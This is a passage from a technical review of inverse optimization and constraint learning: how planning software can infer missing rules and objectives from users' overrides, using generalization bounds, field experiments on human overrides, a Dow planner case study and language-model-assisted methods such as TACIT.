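The analyst can also keep several objectives that fit and see whether they recommend the same plan. *Deciding When to Decide* suggests generating them by repeating the fit with different starting points, penalties or tolerances, then reporting the range of results. On the 12-and-8 day, objectives with ratios between 1 and 1.5 recommend six motors and no machines, and those with ratios between 1.5 and 2 recommend four machines and no motors. This disagreement is a reason to check with the user before relying on either plan. However, the software still needs one recommendation, and a range built from a few fits may miss other objectives that fit.

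Researchers have also studied stability, meaning how much an estimate changes when the records change. Shahmoradi and Lee (2022) showed that noisy data can make existing methods for linear programs unstable. They proposed judging a fit by a quantile of the errors, which limits the influence of a few extreme records. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi, 2026) reports that the resulting problem is NP-hard.

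One method assigns probabilities to the possible weights. It starts from a prior distribution, for example one in which every direction of the weight vector is equally likely, and updates it using an explicit model of where the errors come from. In one version the recorded decisions contain random errors, and in the other the person's weights vary randomly from case to case. The output includes a *credible region*, a set of weights that contains the true ones with a stated probability. In simulations, these regions contained the true weights about as often as stated, and they shrank as records accumulated.

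Obtaining this information takes a lot of computation. The algorithm draws a long series of candidate weights, and the version that allows for errors in the decisions has to solve the forward problem for every record with each candidate. With 100 records and 10,000 candidates, it has to solve a million problems. Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi also restrict their method to convex forward problems with known constraints, so it does not cover MILPs. They assume that the weights are identifiable in their proof that the probabilities concentrate on the true weights.

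The method measures uncertainty about the weights but assumes the rest of the formulation is correct, so it can rule out a choice the user actually makes. In a noise-free version of the motor example, if all directions are equally likely beforehand, the first override leaves a 61% probability that the ratio is between 1 and 1.5 and a 39% probability that it is between 1.5 and 2. For the 12-and-8 day, this means a 61% chance of (6, 0) and a 39% chance of (0, 4). The user's actual choice, (3, 2), has a probability of zero.

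### How many records a guarantee requires

A generalization bound limits the error on new cases, given the number of records. In full, the bound that Fatemi and colleagues proved for error-free decisions, with T records and d unknown weights, holds with probability at least 1 − β:

share of new cases in which the expert's choice is not optimal ≤ (2/T) × (d + log(1/β)).

With 20 weights, 460 records are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 10%. If the incenter is used, that 10% also includes ties, so in the remaining cases the expert's choice is the only best plan.

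The bound depends on demanding assumptions. Every decision must be exactly optimal under one fixed objective of the assumed form, and the feasible region must be known. The cases must also be independent draws from the same distribution as new cases, so a bound based on winter weeks doesn't apply to summer weeks.

Kitaoka relaxed the first of these assumptions in October 2026. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* allows the person's decisions to be suboptimal, and it counts a prediction as a success if the formulation has a unique best decision that is at least as good as the person's in every component. With N records, d weights and at most κ different decisions that the solver could return in any one case, the bound is:

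share of failures ≤ (2/N) × (d log₂(2eNκ²/d) + log₂(2/β)).

It applies to any weights that succeed on all the recorded cases, however the analyst found them, and covers MILPs. Kitaoka also proved that, for a fixed κ, the dependence on the number of records is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors.

The difficulty comes from κ, because d yes-or-no variables allow as many as 2ᵈ decisions, which adds a term of 2d² inside the parentheses. For 20 such variables, the bound requires about 21,000 records to guarantee a failure rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence. With 128 records, the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The method may still work with 128 records, and Kitaoka leaves open whether the d² term is unavoidable.

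Both bounds assume that the constraints are known. When the constraints and objective are learned together, Kitaoka's 2025 work bounds the average suboptimality loss by a quantity proportional to √(d/N), so halving the bound takes four times as many records. This bound requires the recorded decisions to be optimal. A low suboptimality loss also doesn't guarantee correct decisions.

None of these guarantees protects against misspecification, because each assumes that some formulation in the family gives the right decisions.

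### When structure replaces data

An analyst could instead train a general predictor to map case data directly to decisions, without an optimization model. Iraj and Terekhov (2021), in *Comparing Inverse Optimization and Machine Learning Methods*, compared inverse optimization with three standard machine learning methods: Gaussian process regression, random forests and support vector regression. They used simulated convex problems with known constraints and exactly optimal decisions. One version of inverse optimization had the correct form of objective and lacked only its coefficients, while the other had a wrong form.

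In 20 randomly generated problems, with any number of training cases from 1 to 500, the version with the correct form had almost no error and the version with the wrong form had an error of about 8%. The general methods improved with more data, but even on the easiest problems the Gaussian process and the random forest needed about 200 cases to match the wrong form.

The table shows the average error, relative to the size of the correct decision, on a problem whose objective depended on the case data in a complicated way:

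| Method | 100 training cases | 200 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse optimization, correct form | About 0% | About 0% |
| Inverse optimization, wrong form | 7.8% | 7.6% |
| Gaussian process | 15.3% | 10.3% |
| Random forest | 22.2% | 17.8% |
| Support vector regression | 38.8% | 34.8% |

Inverse optimization has an advantage over general predictors because its model already contains the constraints. As the case data change, different constraints determine the best decision, and the pattern of decisions changes abruptly. A general predictor has to learn each pattern and the boundaries between them from examples, whereas the solver computes them from the constraints. When Iraj and Terekhov increased the number of patterns from one to five, the general methods became less accurate but inverse optimization did not. In a model of consumer purchases whose only constraints were that quantities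 could not be negative, a Gaussian process matched the wrong form of inverse optimization after just 20 observations.

These results favor inverse optimization when there are few records, provided that the structure is roughly right. In another experiment, Iraj and Terekhov varied how wrong the form of the objective was. The error was 0.38% with a slightly wrong form, 3.88% when averages replaced the effect of the case data, and 52.28% when the affected terms were left out entirely. The worst of the general methods had an error of 19.03% on the same problem. An override often means that something is missing from the formulation, but one cannot tell from the override whether the resulting error is closer to 0.38% or 52%.

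## Whether human decisions are reliable evidence

Learning from overrides is useful only if people make them for good reasons. A recurring override may reflect a rule that the software lacks, or it may reflect a habit, a shortcut or a mistake, and the record looks the same in each case. Repetition can help distinguish a rule from a one-off disruption, but people also repeat mistakes. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on software that recommends orders to store managers, found that managers constantly postponed recommended orders and rushed to order when the software had recommended nothing. A method that looks for regularities could easily learn this pattern as a rule.

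### Overrides that help and overrides that hurt

Field experiments have found opposite effects of overrides on profits. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that merchants at a retailer of replacement car parts reduced profitability by 5.77% when they overrode a data-driven decision tool. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports that merchants' changes at a spare-parts chain raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. The results may differ partly because merchants in the later experiment changed the demand forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, though the tools and products may have differed too.

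The later experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, and the profit gain from overrides varied widely across products. In the web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues rank the products by gross margin. The top tenth accounts for 66% of the net gain and the top fifth for 97%, while overrides reduced profits in the third and fourth tenths from the bottom. Among established products, merchants changed the forecasts for 82% of high-margin products and 79% of low-margin ones, by an average of 17% and 13% respectively. These overrides raised profits on the high-margin products but had no detectable effect on the low-margin ones. An analyst with only the override records would have considered the overrides in the two groups about equally informative.

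A person can also know something useful and still make a decision worse. If the algorithm's forecast has an error ε and the merchant changes the forecast by η, the variance of the new error is:

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

Every change adds noise, var(η), so it helps only if it offsets more of the algorithm's error than it adds. In this experiment, the changes added about 2,360 to the variance and removed about 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770.

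Merchants in both experiments did well with products in the growth stage. In the later one, they reduced the average squared forecast error on these products by about 60% but barely changed it on established products. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which summarizes field data from a large retailer, likewise reports that overrides help when historical data are limited or uncertainty is high. They can do harm when managers face pressure from stakeholders or have misaligned incentives. People probably do better with new products because they know things that are not yet in the data. But this knowledge may apply only to one product at one time, so a correct override may not reveal a rule worth adding to the formulation.

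At Alibaba's warehouses, software tells workers which items to pack in which box, and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that doing so increased packing time. The paper distinguishes two causes. In an *information deviation*, the worker knows something that the software doesn't and finds a better solution. In a *complexity deviation*, the worker can't or would rather not follow a complicated instruction exactly. A worker might take a larger box for either reason.

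Sun and colleagues trained a model to identify packages for which workers were likely to switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomized experiment, this lowered the switching rate for the targeted packages from 29.5% to 23.8% and their average packing time by 4.5%. Predicting when workers would switch could therefore be useful without determining whether they were right to do so.

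These experiments measure overrides by profit or packing time, so an override made to protect something else counts as a mistake. A 5.77% loss is a good reason not to copy the merchants' decisions if the goal is profit, but it doesn't show whether the merchants misjudged demand or had another aim.

### Checking the learned weights with a planner at Dow

Dixit and colleagues used a more direct check. They inferred the objectives of planners at a Dow plant from the planners' own plans, rather than from overrides, and then asked an expert planner whether the results were right.

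The plant makes eight products on one production unit, always in the same order. Planners decide how long to run each product before switching to the next. One such run is a *campaign*, and a pass through all eight products is a *cycle*. The researchers had 70 plans by several planners, each covering 200 time periods, and treated them as the work of a single decision-maker. They used 50 plans for training and 20 for testing, and repeated this with five random splits. They took the constraints as known and assumed that the objective was a weighted sum of seven penalties:

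- the cost of holding inventory
- inventory below the target range at the start of a campaign
- inventory above that range at the start
- inventory below the target range at the end of a campaign
- inventory above that range at the end
- cycles that are shorter or longer than the planners want
- gaps in production

The researchers learned the weights by minimizing suboptimality loss. Predictions of inventory levels on the test plans were better with the five inventory penalties than with holding cost alone, and better still with all seven. With holding cost alone, the predicted inventory was much lower than what the planners kept. With all seven, the weight on holding cost was zero.

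The researchers drew up eleven hypotheses from the weights and the prediction errors. The planner confirmed nine of them:

| Hypothesis | Verdict | Planner's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Planners don't directly consider holding costs | True | They never calculate them and use target ranges instead |
| Too little inventory is worse than too much | True | Shortages can mean missed sales |
| Inventory matters more at the end of a campaign than at the start | False | If anything, the start matters more |
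| Consistent cycle lengths are important | True | They balance inventory cost against uncertain demand |
| Planners want to avoid downtime | True | They run the plant continuously except for planned shutdowns |
| Planners balance idle time against inventory targets | False | Idling the plant very rarely has a significant benefit |
| Planners care less about later periods | True | They will revise the plan when actual orders arrive |
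| Avoiding low inventory matters more in early periods | True | Early shortages also affect later orders |
| Consistent cycles matter more in later periods | True | Early on, filling current orders comes first |
| Inventory matters more at the start of a campaign than at the end | True | There is more opportunity to correct the end later |
| Some products get more attention than others | True | Profit margins and customers' priorities differ |

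The supposed trade-off between idle time and inventory came from a weight on production gaps that was lower than the weights on shortages. The planner said it should have been much higher. But the recorded plans contained a few gaps, most of them short, and a higher weight would have made those plans look worse. The fit therefore produced a moderate weight, which made a strong rule look like a trade-off. The researchers don't know why the gaps occurred and suggest that outside events may have caused some of them.

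The mistake about the start and end of campaigns appeared when the researchers used one set of weights for all 200 periods. When they divided the plan into four blocks of 50 periods, each with its own weights, shortages at the start of a campaign had the higher weight instead, especially in the early blocks. The planner confirmed this version.

The weights for later periods are harder to interpret, because the planner also said that planners don't put much effort into optimizing those periods. The weight on consistent cycles rose over the course of the plan, which the planner explained as a way of dealing with uncertain demand. But someone who just filled the later periods with cycles of the usual length would produce the same pattern.

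The researchers also let the weights vary by product, so they had to learn up to 224 weights from 50 plans. Predictions improved again, but training took almost 17 hours, compared with about 50 minutes for the version with seven weights. The planner agreed that some products matter more than others, but the researchers never learned whether the learned weights were higher for those products. They note that a high weight on shortages of a product could instead mean that its demand forecasts are consistently too low.

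Nine out of eleven is encouraging, but some of the hypotheses were easy to confirm. The seven penalties came from an interview with a planner, so it's not surprising that a planner agreed cycle lengths and downtime matter. The zero weight on holding cost is stronger evidence for the method because the researchers hadn't expected it.

### Why behavior alone can't separate goals from mistakes

The interview corrected errors that no one could have found from the plans alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an analyst always needs some information or assumption beyond behavior, however much behavior they observe.

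A person can be modeled as a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation, and p is the procedure, biases included, that turns those values into behavior. Together they produce the person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. Even if the analyst knows π completely, any R is consistent with it, because there is always a procedure that ignores R and produces π. The analyst therefore can't use behavior to rule out any reward function without assuming something about p.

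This problem is worse than the ambiguity in the motor example, where new kinds of days ruled out the wrong explanations one by one. That worked only because the analyst assumed that the user chose the best permitted plan. Without such an assumption, observing more days doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which shows that whatever policy a system follows, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss.

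An obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. They show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest. For the motor user, these would be:

- The user wants nothing and changes plans by reflex.
- The user wants only to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
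- The user wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

The proof starts from the fact that a short program can apply the procedure p to the goals R and obtain the policy. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy. Another short program can construct each of the absurd explanations from the policy, so they are at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation. Reversing both the goals and the procedure also takes very little code, so someone who pursues a goal fairly well is about as simple to describe as someone who pursues the opposite goal correspondingly badly.

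The rest of the argument is less rigorous. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic explanation is more complex than the absurd ones because it has to specify the size of every bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The evidence for this conjecture is qualitative, including findings that people disagree about what is rational. The shortest description of someone's behavior may include their real goals and biases, but even then the realistic explanation would only be as simple as the absurd ones.

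Critics have replied that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. Physicists divide what they observe into laws and initial conditions, and an absurd division could fit the observations just as well. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, answers that physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice, but sets of preferences with identical predictions are not, because a system trying to satisfy them would act differently depending on which it adopted. Another objection is that people may not have a reward function at all, in which case there is no true pair to find. This matters less for a rule like x ≥ y, which is a fact about machines and motors rather than about the user's mind.

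The adapted optimization problem (AOP) mainly needs to predict which plans people will leave unchanged, so it can work without separating their goals from their mistakes. Planning software that uses a learned objective to recommend plans nobody has considered does need to separate them, because it is meant to serve people's goals, not just predict their decisions.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Methods that learn from overrides already make such assumptions. Inverse optimization assumes that decisions are nearly optimal, while Bouscary and colleagues assume strict preference, which allows for suboptimal choices like those in one of TACIT's tests. These assumptions exclude the absurd explanations but not ordinary mistakes. For example, a supply planner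 who keeps honoring an expired minimum order does prefer the plan that honors it, so the mistake is consistent with strict preference.

### Aiming to improve on the recorded decision

*Outperformance Inverse Optimization* makes a weaker assumption, which is that people would have accepted more of whatever they achieved. To find weights whose best plan matches or exceeds the person's in every component, Kitaoka minimizes this loss:

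outperformance loss = (the largest c·z over all feasible z) − (the largest c·z over all feasible z that match or exceed x* in every component).

The ordinary suboptimality loss would subtract the score of x* itself. For example, suppose the motor formulation already contains the rule x ≥ y, and a user in a hurry chooses (2, 1), although there is room for another motor or another machine. The user values a machine at 2.5 motors. With the two weights scaled to add up to 1, the losses are:

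| Weights on a motor and a machine | Best plan | Suboptimality loss | Outperformance loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 and 0.71, the user's own | (2, 2) | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | (2, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 0) tie | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | (4, 0) | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The ordinary loss is lowest at equal weights. Those weights are wrong, and a solver using them could recommend making no machines. The outperformance loss is zero whenever a machine is worth at least as much as a motor. With any of these objectives, apart from the tie at equal weights, the solver chooses (2, 2), which is better than what the user chose.

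The method corrects waste but not bad trade-offs. If the user had chosen (3, 1), no other permitted plan would have matched or exceeded it in both motors and machines. The two losses would be identical, and the method would set the value of a machine at exactly one motor.

One of Kitaoka's algorithms alternates between two steps. For each record, it considers the plans that match or exceed the person's plan in every component and picks the one with the highest score under the current weights. It then refits the weights with the ordinary suboptimality loss, as if the person had chosen these plans. The algorithm stops after finitely many rounds if each refit is exact, but it may not find the best weights overall.

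Kitaoka simulated flawed decisions by taking the best solutions to knapsack problems and reducing each quantity by one with a probability of 20%. Each run had 20 records. With the same optimization method for both losses, the outperformance loss led to weights that matched or beat every recorded decision in 98% of runs with 20 unknown weights and 76% of runs with 100, compared with 16% and 0% for the ordinary loss. However, these figures are for the records used in fitting, and the simulated mistakes were exactly the kind that the method can correct. In tests based on researchers' actual citations, the outperformance loss came closer to the goal than the ordinary loss in 92 of 100 runs on one dataset and 81 of 100 on another.

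*Inverse Learning* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2020) lets the analyst decide how far to depart from past behavior. The paper applies its method to diets for people with high blood pressure who are at risk of diabetes. Patients find it hard to keep to a diet that ignores their tastes, but a diet that copies their current meals may not meet the clinical guidelines. The method assumes a linear program with known constraints. The analyst marks some of these as *relevant*, meaning that a good plan might be expected to meet them exactly. Nutritional limits are an example.

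For each relevant constraint, the basic method finds the feasible plan that meets the constraint exactly and is closest to all the recorded plans. It then keeps the closest of these plans and uses the coefficients of the corresponding constraint as the objective, which makes that plan optimal. The recorded plans don't have to be feasible, so the method can also learn from days when a patient broke the guidelines.

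Suppose the hurried user always chooses (2, 1), fractions are allowed, and the capacity and handling limits are the relevant constraints. The closest plan that reaches a limit is (2.5, 1.5), at a distance of 0.71. This plan reaches the handling limit, so the inferred objective is x + y. Because (4, 0) is just as good under this objective, the method recommends (2.5, 1.5) directly instead of leaving the choice to a solver.

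Reaching both limits requires (2, 2), at a distance of 1. Ahmadi and colleagues extend the basic method to offer a range of such plans. In the diet problem, a plan that meets more of the nutritional limits exactly can provide more of the desired nutrients, but its meals are less like what the patient usually eats. Records of past meals can't show how much change a patient would accept.

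## What language models can contribute to finding a missing rule

A purely numerical method uses only the numbers in the motor formulation, so it would return the same result if x and y stood for liters of red and blue paint. An engineer who reads that x counts motors and y counts machines might suspect the missing rule before looking at any overrides. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can supply some of the engineer's background knowledge automatically because they learn from enormous amounts of text, some of it about machinery, staff rosters and delivery routes.

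### What the names of the variables add

A *prior* is what a method assumes about likely rules before it uses the records. After the three motor overrides, two short rules still fit perfectly: x ≥ y, and a limit on machines of one fifth of the capacity. Both predict the user's plan exactly on all three days, so the overrides can't favor either one:

P(x ≥ y | overrides) / P(capacity rule | overrides) = P(x ≥ y) / P(capacity rule).

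The left side compares the probabilities of the two rules after the overrides, and the right side compares them before. If the variable names make x ≥ y a hundred times as likely as the capacity rule, it is still a hundred times as likely after three days of overrides.

Units and the existing formulation provide further clues. The numbers of motors and machines are both counts, so comparing them directly makes sense. If the formulation already required a wheel for every axle, a similar rule for motors would be a natural guess. In practice, the systems described here don't calculate such probabilities. The prior affects which rules the language model proposes, and something else has to check them.

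A sparsity penalty also expresses a prior, that rules are short, but it does not depend on what the terms mean. A language model can use that meaning. Bouscary and colleagues gave a language model the cut that kept two employees apart only on day 7. The model extended the restriction to every day, which recovered the hidden rule exactly.

### When the plausible rule is wrong

The prior has the most influence when the records fit several candidate rules equally well and so can't correct it. Suppose the motor factory really did limit machines to a fifth of its capacity, for some reason peculiar to that site. A language model would probably still propose x ≥ y, which would be consistent with all three overrides. A vendor's general formulation is also most likely to lack rules that are peculiar to one site.

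In Bouscary and colleagues' example, the missing rule was that a computing system could serve request 0 only if it also served every other request. Nothing in the formulation singles out request 0. The search never arrived at a correct formulation when the language model had to propose the missing structure itself. But when the model received the awkward inequality from the numerical search, it rewrote that inequality as the correct rule.

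Across the same tests, formulations based only on proposals from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse than numerical cuts on constraints about particular items, such as two specific employees, giving near-optimal decisions in 29% of test cases compared with 41%. They did better on constraints that applied generally, with 24% compared with 7% for numerical cuts. In these runs the language model also had to guess any numbers in its rules, which made its task harder.

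Language models can still have difficulty with an unusual rule when it is stated explicitly. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one-sentence constraints to standard planning tests. The additions consistently halved the performance of four reasoning models.

Asking a language model the same question several times gives some protection against errors. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) gives a model variable names and descriptions and asks which causal relationships an analysis should require or forbid. It asks five times and keeps only the relationships that appear in every answer. This removes random errors, but a misconception from the model's training text could easily appear in all five answers.

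### Working from a description or an error message

Many researchers use language models to turn a written description of a problem into a formulation. As Bouscary and colleagues point out, this assumes that the description states the requirements. The supply planners who smoothed out production by hand considered this common sense, so they would probably have left it out of a description. A language model might add the constraint x ≥ y without being told to, but nobody could tell from the description alone whether it was a real requirement.

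Another group of systems repairs formulations that fail visibly. For *OptiRepair* (2026), Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang inserted ten kinds of error into working supply-chain models, such as a capacity far below demand. Most of these errors left the model with no feasible plan. The language model received a description of the intended problem, the code, and the solver's list of conflicting constraints. It had 20 steps to loosen, change or remove constraints. A second stage checked the resulting plan against five conditions from inventory theory, one of which is that orders do not fluctuate more at each stage from the shop back to the factory.

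Two small language models trained for the two stages fixed 81.7% of the 284 test problems, compared with 42.2% for the best of 22 general-purpose models. About one in four of the general-purpose models' repairs that restored feasibility violated inventory theory. For instance, raising a capacity limit can make a problem solvable by letting a warehouse order ten times what it can physically handle.

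The stated checks catch such repairs only because somebody knew what to check. The motor formulation has a feasible plan, so the solver reports no error. An analyst who had thought to check for motors would already have written the constraint. An override can serve as the failed check in such cases, although it doesn't identify which condition failed.

### Getting people to state the rule

The simplest way to find a missing rule is to ask the person who follows it, and language models make it easier for that person to explain the rule without learning modeling. *I Want It That Way* (2023) describes MeetMate, a chat program for scheduling meetings. Its designers first had 64 employees of a large technology company keep diaries of their reactions to suggested times for 114 meetings. The reasons people gave, such as collecting a child or needing a break between calls, were often missing from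 their calendars. People may also discover a preference only when they see a suggestion that violates it. For example, someone may realize they want a break when they see two hours of back-to-back meetings. An override can reveal such preferences because it responds to a plan, whereas an interview held before the first plan exists would miss them.

MeetMate's language model turns each preference into a short piece of code that tests whether a proposed time satisfies it. A separate search finds the times that best satisfy the preferences, in order of importance. Before writing the code, the language model checks whether the program has the necessary data. For example, the program can't handle a request for a conference room without access to room bookings. With GPT-3 and GPT-4, this check for missing data was right about 80% of the time. Writing code that used data the program already had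 was much more reliable, and GPT-4's code ran without errors for 97% of the preferences.

Talking to the user can also establish whether a rule is strict, which an override doesn't show. In *U-Define*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) had users write constraints in plain language and label each one as hard or soft. Earlier work had found that numerical weights confused people. A language model translates the hard constraints into formal logic, and a program called a model checker tests whether a plan can violate them. A language model judges the plan against the soft constraints. In studies with general users and experts, people found the system more useful and satisfying with the two labels than without them. However, the model checker tests the plan against the translated rule, so if the translation is wrong, a plan could pass while violating the rule the user meant. In the motor example,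 an analyst who saw the label "hard" would write x ≥ y as a constraint instead of estimating a reward for following it.

Explanations can save a great deal of questioning. Mechqrane and Bessiere (2026), in *Active Constraint Acquisition Using Large Language Models*, worked on constraint acquisition systems that show a user possible solutions and ask whether they are valid. In their version, a user who rejects an example also says why, a language model extracts one or more constraints from the sentence, and the user confirms or rejects each. They compared it with a system that accepts only yes or no:

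| Way of answering, for the rules of Sudoku | Average number of questions |
|---|---|
| Yes or no only | 6,948 |
| Naming the whole row, column or square that breaks a rule | 53 |
| Naming only two cells that clash | 1,698 |
| Sentences based on the answers of 12 students | 47 to 75, depending on the student |

All the users were simulated. For the last row, the researchers had each student explain what was wrong with ten Sudoku grids, then reused those sentences with different numbers. The student whose sentences led to the most questions often wrote that a digit appeared twice in a column without saying which one. Still, the system learned the correct rules for every student.

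Sudoku is a favorable test because its rules are widely published and the students already knew them. A planner who has never put a rule into words may give vaguer answers. The language model also needed a prompt that explained which cells made up each row, column and square, and it would need a similar guide to a factory's vocabulary.

### Learning from behavior with a language model

Language models can also work from behavior alone. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) used a language model for inverse reinforcement learning, having it write the unknown reward function as Python code. The model receives examples of expert and random behavior. A numerical score measures how well each piece of code gives high rewards to the expert's situations and low rewards to the others. The model then revises the better versions, using cases they got wrong, and the cycle repeats.

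The researchers tested the learned rewards by training simulated robots with them. Robots trained on rewards learned with the language model Qwen3-Coder-30B did better on average in three of four tasks than robots trained with two standard neural-network methods, which had 200 demonstrations each. The leads were small compared with the variation between runs, and the standard methods did better on the fourth task. Recovering one reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model on average. The advantage for an analyst is that the learned reward is code a person can read and correct.

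GRACE received no description of the tasks, so its results are weak evidence of how much variable names help. GRACE could also generate new examples by training a robot and watching what the robot did. A company can't run its factory on a doubtful formulation to find out which plans the planner would reject, but past overrides supply rejected plans.

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) comes closer to comparing asking with inferring. Its system, CLIPR, reads examples of requests, such as "get me something to drink", asks the user about preferences that would affect the choice, and then writes a short list of rules. If its accuracy later drops unexpectedly, CLIPR can ask another question, and it adopts a revised rule only if accuracy on earlier decisions doesn't fall. The paper compares CLIPR with other methods, including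 CIPHER, which infers preferences from the difference between a system's output and the user's correction, much as the methods for overrides do.

| Share of choices that matched the user's preference | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about preferences | 50% | 28% | 31% |
| CIPHER, better version | 73% | 44% | 58% |
| CLIPR | 83% | 48% | 67% |

Asking worked better than corrections alone on all three datasets, but results on the second varied so much between language models that the difference there means little. Corrections alone still did much better than no information. CLIPR also used corrections, since it needs to know whether each decision was right. In a separate study, 30 participants found CLIPR less effort than a system that required continual feedback. The rules also worked with a different language model, so a company could keep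 them when it changed models.

These tasks involve choosing from a short list of actions, and the language model can apply a rule such as "always serve drinks cold" directly. Planning software would also need the rule written as an inequality, because its solver can't apply a rule stated in words.

### Whether to ask or infer

The systems differ in what they require from the user:

| Source | What the language model receives | What checks its output | What people have to do |
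|---|---|---|---|
| Ao and colleagues | Description, code and conflicting constraints | A solver and five stated conditions | Write the description and conditions in advance |
| *I Want It That Way* | Chat messages and current constraints | The user's reaction to the next suggestion | Chat until a suggestion suits them |
| Lee and colleagues | Constraints in plain language | A model checker or a language model | State each constraint and label it |
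| Mechqrane and Bessiere | Reasons why an example is wrong | The user's confirmation | Judge examples and explain rejections |
| Hyk and Saisubramanian | Answers to questions | Accuracy on earlier decisions | Answer questions and correct decisions |
| Sapora and colleagues | Expert and random behavior | A numerical score | Supply demonstrations |
| Bouscary and colleagues | The formulation and past overrides | Fit to the overrides | Nothing beyond their usual overrides |

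Asking "Could you use four machines if you had only two motors?" can distinguish x ≥ y from the capacity rule in seconds. Without the question, the analyst has to wait for a day when the two rules lead to different plans, and the records may never include one. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) makes a similar point about software agents. An agent can use feedback that names a constraint to choose what to test next, but without the name it may have to search blindly through many candidates.

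Answering questions takes time from people who are already short of it. Fifty questions are worth answering to get a complete set of rules, but a large company may have many planners, sites and rule changes. Inferring rules from records takes none of the planners' time and can use decisions by people who have since left. People also can't answer every question well. The planner at Dow could list considerations more easily than weigh them, which suggests asking planners about the form of a rule and estimating its numbers from records. A planner who still honors an expired minimum order would also sincerely report it as a rule.

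A system can both infer rules and ask people about them. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that derives candidate rules from a few examples, then questions the user to remove those that overfit. Microsoft's rejection form was a version that required less effort, because managers gave their reasons while the case was still in front of them.

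## Combining numerical cuts and language-model templates in TACIT

TACIT (Templates And Cuts for Interpretable Transformations) uses only past records and does not ask the planner questions. A language model proposes rules, numerical optimization finds most of the numbers in them, and the system keeps a proposal only if it explains more of the records than the current formulation does.

### Scoring a candidate formulation

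Bouscary and colleagues first measure how far a plan falls short of the best one under a candidate formulation:

gap of a plan = (best score − the plan's score) / |best score|.

A plan's gap is its suboptimality loss divided by the best score, or 1 if the candidate forbids the plan. Chan and colleagues point out that this relative loss is generally hard to minimize because the unknown weights appear in both the numerator and the denominator. TACIT avoids this difficulty by computing the gap only for finished candidates.

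A candidate *separates* an override if it meets two conditions:

gap of x* ≤ Δ, and gap of x⁰ ≥ gap of x* + δ.

The tolerance Δ is how far from optimal the person's choice may be, and δ is how much worse the rejected plan must be. If the person accepted the recommendation, only the first condition applies. The *separation loss* is the share of records that the candidate fails to separate.

In an experiment with deliberately imperfect choices, Bouscary and colleagues set Δ at 5% and δ at 0.5%. With those values, the three motor overrides give the following results. Each cell shows the gap of the user's plan, then the gap of the rejected plan.

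| Candidate | Limits 10 and 4 | Limits 20 and 8 | Limits 12 and 8 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original formulation | 6.7%, 0% | 12.5%, 0% | 20%, 0% | 1 |
| Objective 2x + 3y | 0%, 10% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 2/3 |
| y ≤ 2 | 0%, forbidden | both forbidden | 0%, forbidden | 1/3 |
| Objective 2x + 2.9y | 0%, 11.2% | 0%, 1.0% | 1.7%, 3.3% | 0 |
| y ≤ one fifth of the capacity | 0%, forbidden | 0%, forbidden | 0%, forbidden | 0 |
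| x ≥ y | 0%, forbidden | 0%, forbidden | 0%, forbidden | 0 |

The rejected plans tie with the user's on two of the days, so the separation loss penalizes 2x + 3y only because δ is above zero.

The tolerances also allow a wrong objective to have zero loss. On the third day, the objective 2x + 2.9y leads to six motors and no machines, but its loss is zero because the user's plan scores only 1.7% less. Lowering Δ to 1% would exclude this objective, but it would also count the true formulation as a failure whenever the user settled for a plan more than 1% below the best.

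Recorded plans don't include auxiliary variables, so TACIT has to fill them in before it can score a plan. Suppose a delivery company adds a penalty of 20 for each route over 100 miles. The software recommended routes of 60 and 130 miles, and the dispatcher changed them to 95 and 100. To score the recommended plan, TACIT marks only the 130-mile route as long, for a total of 190 + 20 = 210. Marking both routes as long would also satisfy the constraints, but TACIT always uses the valid completion with the lowest total. The dispatcher's plan totals 195, so a candidate with the penalty separates this override. Without the penalty, the dispatcher's plan looks five miles worse than the one it replaced.

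### Removing constraints and adjusting the objective

The search begins by removing every constraint that any recorded choice violates. In one test problem, a company decides which facilities to open and how to divide customers' demand among them. The facilities can handle 1.2 times the capacity stated in the formulation, so users sometimes choose plans that the formulation rules out. TACIT later gives the removed constraints to the language model, which can propose restoring them with a different number.

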